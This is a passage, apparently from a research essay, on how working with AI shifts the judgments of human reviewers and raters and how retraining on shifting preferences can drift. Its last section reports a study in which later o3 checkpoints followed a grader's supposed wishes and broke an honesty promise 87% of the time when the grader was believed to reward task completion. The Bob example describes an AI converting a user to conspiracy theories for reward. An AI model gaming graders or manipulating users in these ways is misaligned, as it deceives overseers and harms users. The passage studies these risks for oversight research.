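The jury research suggests a way to study people who did apply. AI companies sometimes stop projects abruptly, as Katya found when her first one ended after two days. People accepted for a project that never gets going are like the jurors whose trials collapsed. They wanted the work and passed the same tests as other raters, but did almost none of it. Researchers could compare them with people whose projects went ahead, asking both groups about their beliefs and offering them the same choices at the start and again a year later. They would have to include everyone the company accepted, even those who quit in the first week. They would also have to find out why each project ended, because if a client cancelled over poor ratings, the raters themselves were part of the reason.

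## People who check or work alongside AI

People who oversee AI often see its answer while they are deciding, and may see thousands of such answers over months. To test for aftereffects, several research teams had people work with an AI, then switched it off and recorded how they judged alone. Most teams ran the second test within minutes, so their results are evidence of carry-over but provide little evidence about lasting change.

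### Learning an AI's mistakes

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) invented a disease so that no participant would have prior knowledge of it. Participants looked at squares of 2,500 dark and light cells, described as tissue samples. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. (The colors were reversed for the other half, but the description here uses the first version.) A simulated AI correctly labeled 50 of the 60 samples as positive or negative. It labeled the other ten positive, although only 40% of their cells were dark.

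In the second experiment, 100 people judged the 60 samples with the AI's labels and 99 judged them without. Everyone then judged 25 more samples without labels in the same session. While the AI group could see the labels, they misjudged 35% of the 40%-dark samples, compared with 6% in the other group. Without the labels, the AI group still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% in the other group. Five of the last 25 samples were exactly half dark and so had no right answer. The AI group called an average of 2.9 of these positive, and the other group 2.2.

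In a third experiment, with 197 people, one group judged 40 samples with the AI and then 40 without it. Its error rate on the 40%-dark samples barely changed, from 37% to 33%. The other group started alone and misjudged only 7% of these samples, but misjudged 37% once it saw the AI's labels. Having just done the task well alone did not visibly protect this group. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

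Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", but this claim goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from tests given in the same session. They also consider whether the errors continued only because people needed time to start paying attention again. The third experiment counts against this explanation, because errors did not clearly decline across the 40 samples people judged without advice.

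In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) had 86 medical students do the same task, half of them with the AI for the first 60 samples. All the students then judged 25 samples unaided. Those who had used the AI misjudged 26% of the samples that were 40% dark, compared with 1% in the control group, and called 76% of the evenly split samples positive, compared with 39%. They did slightly better on the other samples, but the control group made only about a dozen mistakes in 645 answers on those, so there was little room for improvement.

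A lower threshold for calling a sample positive could explain all of these results. The AI behaved as if a sample became positive at 40% dark cells instead of just over 50%. A student who adopts that threshold will get the 40% samples wrong and call the evenly split ones positive. She will also make fewer mistakes on the 60% samples, which are now well above her threshold. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make the same point in their discussion of the medical students. If so, the students could still tell dark from light as well as before but had learned a different rule for classifying the samples.

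Probably only some people learned the AI's rule. In the second experiment of 2023, the AI group's error rate without AI help averaged 18%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. If 18% of the group had misjudged every such sample and everyone else none, the standard deviation would have been 38. The actual figure is close enough to that to suggest that a minority adopted much of the AI's rule, while most people made few of its mistakes.

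### Judging before the AI answers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested an arrangement in which people give their own opinion first, which might be expected to keep them independent. They began by showing 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asking whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image classifier on those answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

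Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then for 300 rounds with the classifier. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. They answered "sad" about 50% of the time when working alone. With the classifier, their first answers were "sad" 51% of the time in the first 50 rounds and 61% in the last 50. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, so they couldn't have been copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's showed no such drift.

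The classifier exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, of which 53% were "sad", it classified every set as sad, because always giving the more common answer is the best guess when the labels contain no other information.

In a second task, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Thirty rounds with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high pushed their own estimates up by 2 points. Thirty rounds with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two effects were about equal relative to how much scores varied, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. An overseer may therefore sincerely believe that a faulty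 system has not affected her when it has.

In both tasks, the AI was still present when the drift was measured, but in a third experiment it was not. People picked which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and then picked again. White men made up 85% of the generated pictures. People chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward, while a group that looked at abstract patterns instead stayed at about 28%. People made their second choices straight after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long such effects last.

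It is still worth asking overseers to record their own verdict before they see the AI's answer to a case, so that the answer doesn't influence their verdict. This doesn't undo what they have absorbed from the AI's answers to the last 300 cases.

### Solving less and giving up sooner

An AI that is always right may still leave people worse at working alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, a session of about 13 minutes, some participants could use a chatbot supplied with the answers while they worked on 12 fraction problems. They then lost access to it without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve.

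| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and a score that low was hard to get with a chatbot supplying the answers. Together with a simple attention check, this removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members. The second experiment screened people with a short test beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points (p = 0.02), and the gap in skipping could have been due to chance (p = 0.24).

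In that experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who had not used the chatbot at all solved 89%. All of them had scored about the same on the opening test. But they chose how to use the chatbot, and the most determined may have chosen not to use it.

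These results don't show that anyone lost a skill. The control group had just practiced on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many in the AI group had let the AI solve theirs. To tell lost skill from missed practice, the researchers would need a third group that spent the same quarter of an hour on something unrelated. The skipping is more relevant to what people choose, because there was no penalty for it and so it mostly reflects willingness to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a chatbot finish problems in seconds come to feel that a problem takes too long. That would change how much effort they consider reasonable, though the change might not last until the next day.

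Evidence from schools is no more conclusive. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bastani and colleagues. In the experiment, 44 high-school classes practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version or neither, and took an exam minutes later. The classes with the ordinary chatbot scored about 5 points out of 100 lower than those with neither, but after a correction for the small number of classes, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). The tutoring version greatly improved practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

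### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after the software became routine at four Polish centers, doctors working without it found fewer adenomas than they had before it was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the figures. In the three months before the software was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

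According to The Hospitalist, after the software arrived, the centers chose at random which colonoscopies to do with it. The unaided ones are therefore a fair sample of the later period, but that period may have differed from the earlier one in its patients or season. The drop was larger in centers that had started with higher rates, which surprised the researchers. Chance would produce the same pattern, since a center with an unusually good first three months will usually do less well in the next three. But chance explains the differences between centers better than it explains a drop across all four.

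The doctors were also still using the software for other patients. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using such software. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After |
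|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the inexperienced doctors. After it was removed, neither group differed detectably from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest starting rates each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the "after" phase, which made their group's overall rate look better than it was. On average, colonoscopies in that phase took place about four months later than those with the software for the experienced doctors, and about six months later for the inexperienced ones. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing whether changes last.

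This study does not clearly refute the Polish result, because its phases came in a fixed order, its before-and-after estimates do not adjust for changes in the mix of patients, and it measured polyps rather than adenomas. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterward were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Both studies are therefore compatible with a modest loss. Doctors may also look less carefully while software is used with half of their patients, and recover once it is permanently removed.

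### Novices who improved

Practicing with AI can also make people better at working without it. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomized experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical trainees learned to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. After a one-hour lecture, they watched a 25-minute workshop on ten cases and then diagnosed 30 scans. The AI diagnosed 25 of the 30 correctly.

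In the first experiment, one group saw the AI's markings and predictions during the workshop and then worked without them. In the second, one group had the AI for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. Without the AI, both groups diagnosed more accurately than trainees who had never had it.

The researchers also calculated what would happen if three trainees from the same group voted on each scan. Voting helps most when people make different mistakes. If each member is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If all three always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%.

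| Group, working unaided | One trainee | Majority of three, if mistakes were unrelated | Majority of three, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no AI | 67.8% | 75.6% | 70.5% |
| First experiment, AI in the workshop | 71.0% | 79.7% | 73.3% |
| Second experiment, no AI | 77.8% | 87.4% | 82.1% |
| Second experiment, AI for the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 95.8% | 93.2% |

Trainees who had seen the AI in the workshop scored 6.4 points below what they could have reached if their mistakes had been unrelated, compared with 5.1 points for those who had not seen it. Shared training seems to have made their mistakes slightly more alike. The gap was only 2.6 points for those who had practiced with the AI, and He and colleagues conclude that using it during practice kept their mistakes varied.

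That conclusion is doubtful, because a group that is nearly always right can't fall far below the accuracy expected if its members' mistakes were unrelated. The voters who had practiced with the AI were wrong on 6.8% of scans, about 1.6 times the 4.2% expected from unrelated mistakes. The ratio for the second experiment's control group was 1.4. Practice with the AI left people making fewer mistakes, but by this measure their remaining mistakes overlapped at least as much as before.

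Several differences could explain why these trainees learned and Liu's participants did not. The scan stayed in view, so the trainees could connect each prediction with what they saw, and the best performers won a prize. A person who types "answer?" into a chatbot has no reason to look at the fractions. The trainees also had few other ways to learn what a malignant nodule looks like, whereas most of Liu's participants could already do fractions. In both cases, the unaided test came directly after the practice, so the gains and losses may both fade.

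### Auditors and their pass rates

McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, studied auditors at Headway, an American network of mental health providers. The auditors are licensed therapists whose whole job is to check the notes other therapists write after a first appointment. They pass or fail each note on 13 items, such as whether it covers the patient's history of trauma. From August 2025, they saw a language model's recommendation for each item and the passages it was based on. The study compares ten auditors' ratings of 9,711 notes from the four months before the change with their ratings of 2,677 notes from the two months after.

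The average pass rate rose by only about 2 points, but individual auditors' rates on individual items changed by between −35 and +35 points. On items where an auditor agreed with the model on less than 90% of notes, her pass rate mostly stayed the same. The large shifts, in both directions, came on items where auditors almost always agreed with the model. For example, pass rates rose for trauma history and fell for an evidence-based treatment plan.

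Deference to the model would produce this pattern. Suppose an auditor used to pass 60% of notes on trauma history and the model passes 90%. If she now agrees with the model on 98% of notes, she must be passing between 88% and 92% of them, about 30 points more than before. If she agrees with it on only 70%, she can still be passing 60%.

But the same pattern would appear if the model were helping her do the job properly. Therapists may mention trauma anywhere in a long note, and an auditor who used to miss these mentions would now find them and pass more notes. McLeod and colleagues had no independent set of correct ratings to check which explanation was right. The notes may also have improved, since Headway retrains therapists who fail their audits, and graders' criteria can drift without any AI advice.

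Headway could find out whether the notes or the auditors changed by running the model on the old notes. If its recommendations matched the auditors' earlier ratings 98% of the time, the notes have changed, whereas a 65% match would mean the auditors have changed. The model was still on the screen throughout the second period, so the study can show at most a change in how the auditors rate while working with it. To show that they have a new standard for a good treatment plan, Headway would have to hide the recommendations and find that their ratings stayed the same.

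### Skill, threshold or preference

An overseer who starts letting more errors through may have become worse at spotting them, or she may spot them as well as ever and require more evidence before she objects. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. It uses two figures, the share of faulty items that a person flags (H) and the share of sound items that she flags by mistake (F):

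d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose an accountant checks 100 faulty and 100 sound invoices drafted by an AI, once before and once after working with it for a year. d′ measures how well she tells faulty invoices from sound ones, and c measures how much evidence she requires before she flags one. In the formulas for both, z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

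| | Faulty invoices flagged | Sound invoices flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| After, if only her threshold rose | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| After, if only her skill fell | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

She catches 69 faulty invoices in both of the later cases, so a manager who counts only caught errors can't tell the two cases apart. Training might restore her skill, but it would do little to change her threshold.

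An experiment with 289 medical students shows how easily researchers can confuse learning a rule with becoming more likely to give a particular answer. Cabitza and Vicente gave the students AI support while they diagnosed cases that partly followed a rule they hadn't been told. Students who also learned after each case whether they and the AI were right later scored 56% on cases that depended on the rule, while those who received only advice scored 48%. But Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the right answer to every one of those test cases was "positive", so the first group may have discovered the rule or may just have become more likely to say "positive". That group scored somewhat lower on the other cases, 74% against 78%, which fits the second explanation.

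The accountant's threshold for flagging an invoice can rise without her preferences changing. She may flag fewer invoices because she believes the AI rarely makes mistakes, because she now minds delaying a sound invoice more than missing a faulty one, or because her idea of a fault has become looser. To find out which, one could first tell her how many of the invoices are faulty. If her threshold drops back, her beliefs had changed. If it drops only when she also loses money for each fault she misses, she had probably come to care less about missing them. If it stays high even then, she is likely to be using a new standard or acting out of habit.

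None of the experiments with AI assistance went this far. In the experiment with the fictitious disease, people had no reason to prefer one answer over the other, so they most likely carried over a rule, or a belief that the AI knew something about close cases. People could have skipped the fraction problems because they preferred less effort. The colonoscopy figures don't show whether doctors had become less able to see abnormalities or were looking less carefully.

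### What happens to the check

A person checks an AI independently if she is no more likely to be wrong about a case when the AI is wrong about it too. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. The simulated AI in the medical students' experiment was wrong about one case in six. Suppose the students reviewed a system like it and made the same mistakes as they did when working alone. The control group would miss 1% of the AI's errors, so both the AI and the reviewer would be wrong about one case in 600. Students who had previously worked with the AI would miss 26% of its errors, or about one case in 23. Yet the two groups' accuracy over all the cases would be about 98% and 96%, a difference few employers would worry about.

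A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers have learned from the same AI. Two people who each miss 26% of its errors would both miss about 7% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If both had adopted the same lower threshold, they would miss the same cases, and the second reviewer would catch almost nothing new. Switching the AI off for a while and having the same people decide alone would not be enough either, because some of them would keep applying its rule.

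A lasting change would also distort companies' measurements of their AI systems. Many companies judge an AI by how often human reviewers agree with it. If reviewers start to answer more like the AI, agreement rises even if the AI has not improved. McLeod and colleagues raise this concern about their own auditors, whose ratings serve as the benchmark for the model that advises them.

Carry-over does not always weaken a check. Someone who has practiced with an accurate system may become better at catching a different system's errors, and a threshold learned from one AI does little extra harm when she reviews another with different faults. The damage depends on how much her mistakes overlap with those of the system she is checking now. To measure this overlap, an employer needs cases whose correct answers have been established independently, including the kinds the AI gets wrong. Overseers and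 comparable people who have never used the AI would judge these cases without its advice, then do so again some months after the overseers had stopped working with it. The Norwegian study had the necessary delay, but a detection rate can't show whether the polyps doctors still miss are the ones the software would also have missed.

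## What happens when training moves the preferences it aims at

Companies collect ratings of a chatbot, train it on them, and then collect ratings of the new version. If the work changes what raters prefer, their preferences shift between rounds, and training shifts the chatbot toward the new ones. Even a brief change in preferences can have this effect if it lasts until the rater submits a rating.

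### Three sources of movement

Raters' answers can move because of the role, because of exposure to the model's outputs, or because training rewards the model for influencing people.

The role of training an AI can change people's answers because they know it will learn from them, as happened with the bargaining players, even if they never see anything the AI produces. Exposure to a model can also change people's answers as they grow used to its output. The people who judged faces alongside a biased classifier drifted toward its answers, although this did not benefit the classifier.

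Influence, as used here, requires an incentive. Suppose people who believe confident answers are usually correct give a chatbot higher ratings. If some of its replies lead people to believe this, training will make those replies more common, even if no engineer intended it. Engineers can remove that incentive by changing what the training rewards, but this would not address the effects of the role or exposure, which can change people's answers without any incentive in the model.

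### A small push that grows

An invented example shows how the role and exposure can combine. Suppose raters say how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and that all of them would have said 50 before they took the job. Once they are in the role, they answer

(1 − w) × 50 + w × m + c

Here m is the chatbot's current bluntness, w is how strongly its outputs pull the raters, and c is the push from the role. The chatbot's bluntness starts at 50, and after each round the company sets it to the raters' average answer.

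| Situation | w | c | Chatbot after each of four rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and exposure | 0.5 | 4 | 54, 56, 57, 57.5 | 58 |
| Exposure only | 0.5 | 0 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 |
| Role only, with raters not yet influenced by the chatbot | 0 | 4 | 54, 54, 54, 54 | 54 |
| Role and strong exposure | 0.9 | 4 | 54, 57.6, 60.8, 63.8 | 90 |

The chatbot settles at 50 + c/(1 − w), where c is the role's push and w is the pull. With a pull of 0.5, a push of 4 points shifts the chatbot by 8, because raters get used to a chatbot that their own earlier answers made blunter. Exposure has no effect by itself in this example, but it amplifies the role's effect.

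The company's records would look reassuring throughout. In the first round, the raters want a chatbot 4 points blunter than the one they have, and by the end they want exactly the one they have. Anyone who measures success by how well the chatbot matches its raters' preferences would conclude that training has worked, although it has moved the chatbot 8 points away from what the same people wanted before they were hired.

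Real people won't follow a straight-line formula, but *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) points out that a linear response approximates any response to a model's predictions. The formula should therefore be a fair guide when movements are small. It is least reliable in the last row of the table, where the chatbot ends up far from 50.

The example also assumes that training moves the chatbot exactly to the raters' average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how optimizing a learned reward can amplify a bias in raters' comparisons, so that a chatbot agrees with users more after training than before. If training put the invented chatbot 1.5 times as far from 50 as the raters' average, it would settle at 74 instead of 58.

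### Whether retraining settles down

The example is a simple case of *performative prediction*, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Organizations usually cope with such changes by retraining their models on new data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining stops changing the model. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that results from its own use, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. The chatbot at 58 is stable in this sense.

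They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. γ is how sharply the loss, or penalty for errors, curves upward around its lowest point, and β is how fast the loss's slope can change when the model or the data change. If the company measures its error by squaring it, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. Moving the chatbot by 1 point moves the raters' answers by w points, so ε is the size of w. The chatbot is therefore certain to settle if the raters' answers move less than it does. If w is 1, the raters have no fixed preference of their own, and the chatbot becomes 4 points blunter every round.

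Raters who react against the chatbot can also keep it from settling. Suppose they tire of whatever it overdoes, so that w is −1. They answer 54 when it is at 50, and 50 when it is at 54, so the company moves it back and forth between the two forever.

Real training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires *strong convexity*, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction. The Bradley–Terry loss isn't strongly convex, because adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted choices, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large values, which would fix this problem in a simple model but not in a large neural network. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any one of the conditions fails.

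A stable model may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is exactly right. But a forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error. The chance of heads is then only about 77%, so the forecast is nearly 7 points too high, but the coin is more predictable, which more than makes up for the error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

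A forecaster predicting a person instead of a coin could improve its results by making that person easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this because it treats the latest data as fixed, but a system trained on its results over time could learn to do it.

### When training rewards influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to analyze such systems. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts over time. This description consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. Because the reward function stays fixed, the description cannot represent a person whose preferences change.

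Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, adds a set of "cognitive states" that the person might be in. A cognitive state, θ, covers anything that affects her judgments, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each has its own reward function, R_θ. The rule for what happens next now covers the person as well as the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. The same step can score well under one θ and badly under another.

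In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores conspiracy content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at 100. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. There are several ways to decide which of Bob's two sets of scores should count.

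If the AI scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy content score −100, 100 and 100, for a total of 100, while doing nothing scores 0. For any period longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize long-run engagement implicitly use this objective.

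Suppose the AI is trained to satisfy Bob's initial preferences. If he starts out in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone, which seems right. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to recover, it will convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Retraining may not help, because when the company next asks Bob what he wants, he will again request conspiracy theories.

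An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can also change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though each step then scores −10 by his new preferences.

If the AI is scored by Bob's final preferences, it has a reason to convert him even if it acts only once, because the converted Bob will do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary training on human feedback similar, since a rater judges a reply after reading it. If a bad reply persuades her that it is good, she gives it the same credit as a good one.

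Shortening the period over which the AI collects reward doesn't reliably help. It prevents plans that take many steps, and in Bob's case it removes the incentive to convert him. However, an AI rewarded only for the next click will favor clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust comes later.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows a plan only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

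The mathematics can't settle whether Bob is right before or after his preferences change. Suppose the AI offers him a statistics course that he dreads beforehand and values afterward. The scores could be the same, but most people would approve of this influence. Since θ combines beliefs with preferences, a DR-MDP also doesn't show whether Bob learned something or acquired a new taste.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an AI that takes no action, so their framework can miss changes caused by the rating job itself. Suppose raters' answers start at 50 and the job alone moves them to 54, even when the chatbot they rate never changes. A trained chatbot that also left them at 54 would then count as having no influence. To detect the job's effect, researchers have to compare raters with people who never took the job.

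### Newer models of changing preferences

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on DR-MDPs but propose controlling how AI influences people's preferences over time, rather than choosing one set of preferences to satisfy. They want preferences to develop in a way that is coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. They also stress that asking for a preference can help create it, so a company can't avoid influencing people by collecting ratings carefully. Their proposal fits the evidence on choosing and grading, but someone still has to decide whether a particular change is well informed or manipulative, which is the hard part of Bob's case.

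Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind built on that proposal in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which simulates people with personal assistants. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls her toward it. Because the estimate is always slightly out of date, the assistant pulls her toward values she used to hold. Meanwhile, the world changes, and so do the values that would serve her best.

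When the world changes at a steady speed v, a single user's values trail the best ones by

v × (α + λ) / (λ × u)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its estimate, and u is how readily the user adapts to the world. With the simulation's default values (v = 0.002, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and u = 0.05), she trails by 0.08, twice as much as she would without the pull (0.04). But the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate is v/λ, or 0.02, however strong the pull is, so a company that checked only whether the assistant matched its user would miss the problem, as with the blunt chatbot.

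The simulation assumes that there is a best set of values for the world at each moment. Someone who refuses to adapt to an unjust society counts as lagging behind, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be a moral necessity.

In the invented chatbot example, raters always feel some pull back toward 50. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyze what happens without that pull. In their setup, people pick their favorites from a model's outputs, the company trains the next model on those favorites, and people's preferences drift toward the new model's average output. Wei and colleagues assume this drift rather than measure it, though they cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions.

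They proved that an output with a large enough head start eventually takes over completely. In a simplified version of their model, suppose that 60% of outputs are plain and 40% are flowery, and people's preferences start with the same slight lean. If people choose from many outputs at a time and fully adopt each new average, the plain share can rise from 60% to 65%, 71%, 79% and 87% in four rounds. If the flowery style had started with 60%, it would have taken over instead.

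If half of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference set from outside the loop, divided evenly between the styles, the plain share falls to 57%, then 55%, and approaches 50%. Wei and colleagues proved that with a large enough share of reference data, the system reaches the same end state wherever it starts. That end state depends partly on the reference set, so somebody has to choose whose preferences the set includes.

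### Preferences before, during or after the role

A company whose raters have changed could train its AI toward what they wanted before the job, during it or after it.

Raters' preferences before the job are probably closest to those of the public, who mostly use chatbots without rating them for a company. If raters come to want a bluntness of 58 while everyone else still wants 50, a chatbot set to 58 suits its raters and few others. The strongest objection to training toward the earlier preferences is that raters may have changed because they learned something, as Ana did when she found out that a short reply about a painkiller can leave out the maximum dose. Training a chatbot toward her earlier judgment would preserve a mistake she has since corrected.

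There are reasons to use the preferences people express while training an AI, even when they differ from their usual ones. People can sensibly want an AI to follow a stricter rule than they follow themselves, just as someone can vote for a speed limit that she often breaks. A player who would normally accept a $2 offer may have thought harder about fairness once an AI was going to learn from her.

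But people trying to teach an AI may not report what they want. Suppose Ana wants the chatbot's bluntness to be 50 and it is now 40. If she expects the company to move it only halfway toward her answer, she will answer 60. If the company takes her answer literally, the chatbot ends up at 60 instead of the 50 she wanted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from research on such behavior that ratings are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. On that view, a company has to ask what a rater was trying to achieve with her answer before using it as a target.

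The preferences raters have after leaving the role are the best informed of the three, because by then they know how AI replies go wrong. They also no longer have a guideline to follow. But a training process can make people approve of it. If exposure has made raters fond of the chatbot's habits, they will still say afterward that they like the chatbot, as the converted Bob would.

Combining the three doesn't remove the difficulty. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes that people weigh the values of their past, present and future selves. A company could average Ana's 50 and 58 in this way, but the average would partly reflect her old mistake if she has learned something, or the chatbot's influence if it has merely worn her down.

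Which preferences count should therefore depend on why they changed, but choices alone seldom reveal why. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analyzed 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice was hard.

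Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Some people relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a company should prefer their early answers, or working out what mattered most to them, in which case the late answers are better. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, but they found that models trained on the least consistent people's choices made more mistakes. For most of the sessions tested, the mistakes became more frequent with later choices.

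The study lasted about two weeks at most and had no comparison group. About two-thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks dropped out before a third session, so those who remained may have been unusually patient. But collecting more choices from the same people would not have shown why they made them.

A company could learn more about why its raters' preferences changed by giving the raters' new information to people who have never done the job. Suppose experienced raters mark short medical replies down and explain that such replies leave out doses. The company tells a group of newcomers about the missing doses and asks them to rate the same replies. If the newcomers now agree with the experienced raters, the change was probably learning, and the company should use the experienced raters' answers. If the newcomers understand the point but still disagree, something else has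 changed, and the company needs a reason to put its raters' taste above the public's. This test will miss skills that take practice, which an explanation can't teach, but it is still better than simply assuming that the raters have learned something or been harmed.

### Models that follow the grader

Temporary shifts in raters' preferences would do less harm if an AI treated ratings as evidence of what its users want. It might then recognize that a rater was exaggerating or applying a rule that made sense only for the project. Recent evidence suggests that some training encourages models to aim for a high score instead.

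*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a run without safety training. An automated grader scored the model's work. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that serves users. The researchers therefore gave copies of each version false beliefs in which what the grader rewarded conflicted with what users wanted.

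The researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader who preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, and a second copy's documents described the reverse. If both copies shift toward the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader. Højmark and colleagues ran similar comparisons between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, but their behavior changed little when the conflict was between two other parties.

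In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | When it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | When it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. How honest the later version was therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

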